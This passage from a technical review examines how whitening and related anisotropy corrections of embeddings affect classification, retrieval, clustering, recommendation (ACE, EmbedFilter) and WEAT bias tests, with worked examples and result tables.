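How removing the mean helps is less clear. Subtracting the mean without rescaling changed the first model's score by only 0.07 points, whereas subtracting it and rescaling every vector to length 1 added 0.59. Rescaling doesn't affect cosines, so the difference must come from tasks that use the vectors in other ways, such as feeding them to a trained classifier.

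### Useful scale and amplified noise

A linear classifier could in principle undo whitening. But regularization or early stopping biases the classifier toward high-variance directions, and whitening removes this bias, as with the probes discussed earlier. If those directions carry most of the information, the classifier may then fit more noise.

Whitening can harm cosine similarity more than a trained classifier, because cosine similarity has no weights that could adapt. Suppose an embedding has 10 informative directions with a variance of 10 each and 990 noisy ones with a variance of 0.01 each. Two sentences that share the same informative part but have independent noise have a cosine of about 100/109.9 = 0.91. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, and their cosine is about 10/1,000 = 0.01. The typical size of the cosine between unrelated sentences also falls, from 0.29 to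 0.03, but the pair's cosine still goes from about three times this chance level to a third of it.

Low-variance directions can also be the informative ones. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* used the squared length of whitened image embeddings to detect images from a different dataset. The AUROC ranged from 0.895 to 0.974 across two encoders and two reference datasets. Using only the low-variance directions gave nearly the same results, while using only the high-variance directions did much worse. Unusual images evidently stand out in directions where ordinary images vary little, so whitening suits this task even though it hurts others.

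### Retrieval and clustering

Ordinary language models have more to gain from a correction than trained embedding models. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, used three of them to embed texts without any further training. They found that the embeddings pointed towards frequent but uninformative tokens such as "the". Their method, EmbedFilter, takes the principal directions of the unembedding matrix (computed without centering), discards the strongest and the weakest, and keeps the middle half. With a prompt that asks for a one-word summary of the text, it changed benchmark scores by these numbers of points:

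| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | +6.4 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Retrieval | +7.4 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Clustering | +4.3 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Classification | +1.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The gain was smallest for classification in all three models. A likely reason is that a trained classifier can learn to ignore unhelpful directions, while retrieval and clustering use the distances unchanged.

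Wu and colleagues also report that the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix encode frequent tokens even more than the strongest do. Whitening with the unembedding statistics would amplify those weak directions, whereas EmbedFilter deletes them. Whitening with the statistics of the text embeddings might not amplify them, because a direction that is weak in the unembedding matrix can be strong among the embeddings.

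*Fusion Embedding* (2026) tested standardization in text-to-audio and audio-to-text retrieval by standardizing the output of a fixed text model and training an audio model to match the standardized output. With the simplest input format, the average cosine between captions was 0.946, and standardization raised the share of searches with the right answer in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the text model's intended input format, the average cosine was only 0.61 to 0.64, and the gain shrank to 3.3 points (59.3% to 62.6%). Using the intended format therefore seems to have helped about as much as standardization.

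Full whitening was unsuitable there because it mixes coordinates, and the text model's embeddings are meant to work when shortened to their first few hundred coordinates. Standardization preserves this property because it treats each coordinate separately.

One reason to keep some anisotropy for clustering is that separate clusters create unequal variance. Take two equally large clusters in 100 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, whose centres lie 10 units apart. The average squared distance is 200 within a cluster and 300 between clusters. The gap raises the total variance along the line between the centres to 26. Whitening scales that variance back to 1, and the squared distances become about 198 and 202. The clusters still exist, but they are much harder to detect with a distance-based algorithm. Ren and colleagues similarly link the harm from whitening to an argument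 by Mickus and colleagues (2024) that some anisotropy preserves useful cluster structure.

### Controlling anisotropy in recommendation

Some recommendation systems use a language model's embeddings of product descriptions as starting vectors, then train on customers' purchase histories. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *ACE*, adjust how even these vectors are instead of whitening them completely. They decompose the matrix of item embeddings into principal directions with singular values σᵢ, which measure the items' overall size along each direction, and replace each σᵢ with

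σᵢ / √(σᵢ² + λ)

When λ is 0, every direction gets the same size, as in whitening. When λ is very large, the original proportions return. For singular values of 10 and 1, the ratio between the sizes of the two directions is 1 at λ = 0, about 1.4 at λ = 1, and 7.1 at λ = 100. This is like adding a ridge term to the variances, except that Lee and colleagues don't centre the embeddings first.

The table gives the share of cases in which the customer's next item was among the top 20 recommendations, with SASRec as the recommendation model:

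| Starting vectors | Beauty products | Toys | Yelp | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 26.4% |
| Top principal components | 11.8% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| WhitenRec+ (whitening in groups) | 11.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 27.7% |
| AlphaFuse | 12.6% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 28.0% |
| ACE | 12.9% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 28.3% |

ACE performed best on all four datasets, but only slightly better than AlphaFuse, which keeps the most meaningful directions fixed and retrains the rest. ACE's lead was larger with another recommendation model, GRU4Rec, where it beat the best competitor on Yelp by a relative 12.4%.

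Lee and colleagues argue that whitening destroys useful differences in scale and note that WhitenRec+ sometimes does worse than plain principal components. On this measure, it did worse in two of their eight comparisons and better in the other six. WhitenRec+ also passes the vectors through a learned projection, so its results don't isolate the effect of whitening. Comparing ACE at λ = 0 with ACE at its best λ is a fairer test of their argument.

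### Word-association tests for bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines to measure whether a model associates one group of words more closely with certain attributes than another group. One test asks whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. For a name w, the association s(w) is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. The effect size is

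d = (mean of s over the first group − mean of s over the second) / (standard deviation of s over both groups)

Here d is an effect size rather than a dimension. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on their seven models, before and after ZCA whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Another seven stayed significant while their effect size changed by more than 0.5. Some changes were dramatic:

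| Model | Test | Effect size before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental and physical disease, permanence | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GPT-2 | Maths and arts, gender | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| GloVe | European- and African-American names, pleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Compressing the cosines can't by itself keep real associations from reaching significance in WEAT, although Ono and colleagues suggest that it does under severe anisotropy. If every cosine changes from c to mc + k, with m positive, k cancels in each word's association score s(w), and m cancels in the effect size d. The significance test compares the actual grouping of words with shuffled groupings, and m scales all their scores equally, so the result stays the same. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.997 therefore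 isn't a problem in itself for WEAT. The effect sizes changed because whitening altered the cosines unevenly, giving more weight to directions that had little influence before.

This also explains why the average cosine didn't predict how many results would change. RoBERTa, at 0.954, had one change in significance, while word2vec, at 0.059, had three.

It is harder to decide whether the original or the whitened embeddings give the right result. Ono and colleagues point out that people reliably find weapons less pleasant than musical instruments, so a model that lacks this association before whitening probably has distorted cosines. GPT-2's large improvement on word-similarity ratings after whitening supports this. But by the same standard, whitening made SimCSE-RoBERTa worse, because the association almost disappeared.

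The tests on names have no such known answer, and they account for eight of the 12 results that lost significance. In these tests, whitening may have removed a distortion or obscured a real association with noise. It is harder to tell which because, for the transformer models, Ono and colleagues computed the whitening map from sentence vectors but applied it to word vectors, each an average over up to 20 sentences. They also acknowledge that a different reference text or ridge term could change the results, and recommend reporting the original and whitened figures together.

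Whitening has little effect on some other conclusions. In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) embedded lists of words that people produced in psychological tasks and measured the distances between successive steps. People with Parkinson's disease or a form of dementia made larger jumps on average than healthy participants. Repeating the analyses with ZCA-whitened embeddings produced only minor differences in the group comparisons.
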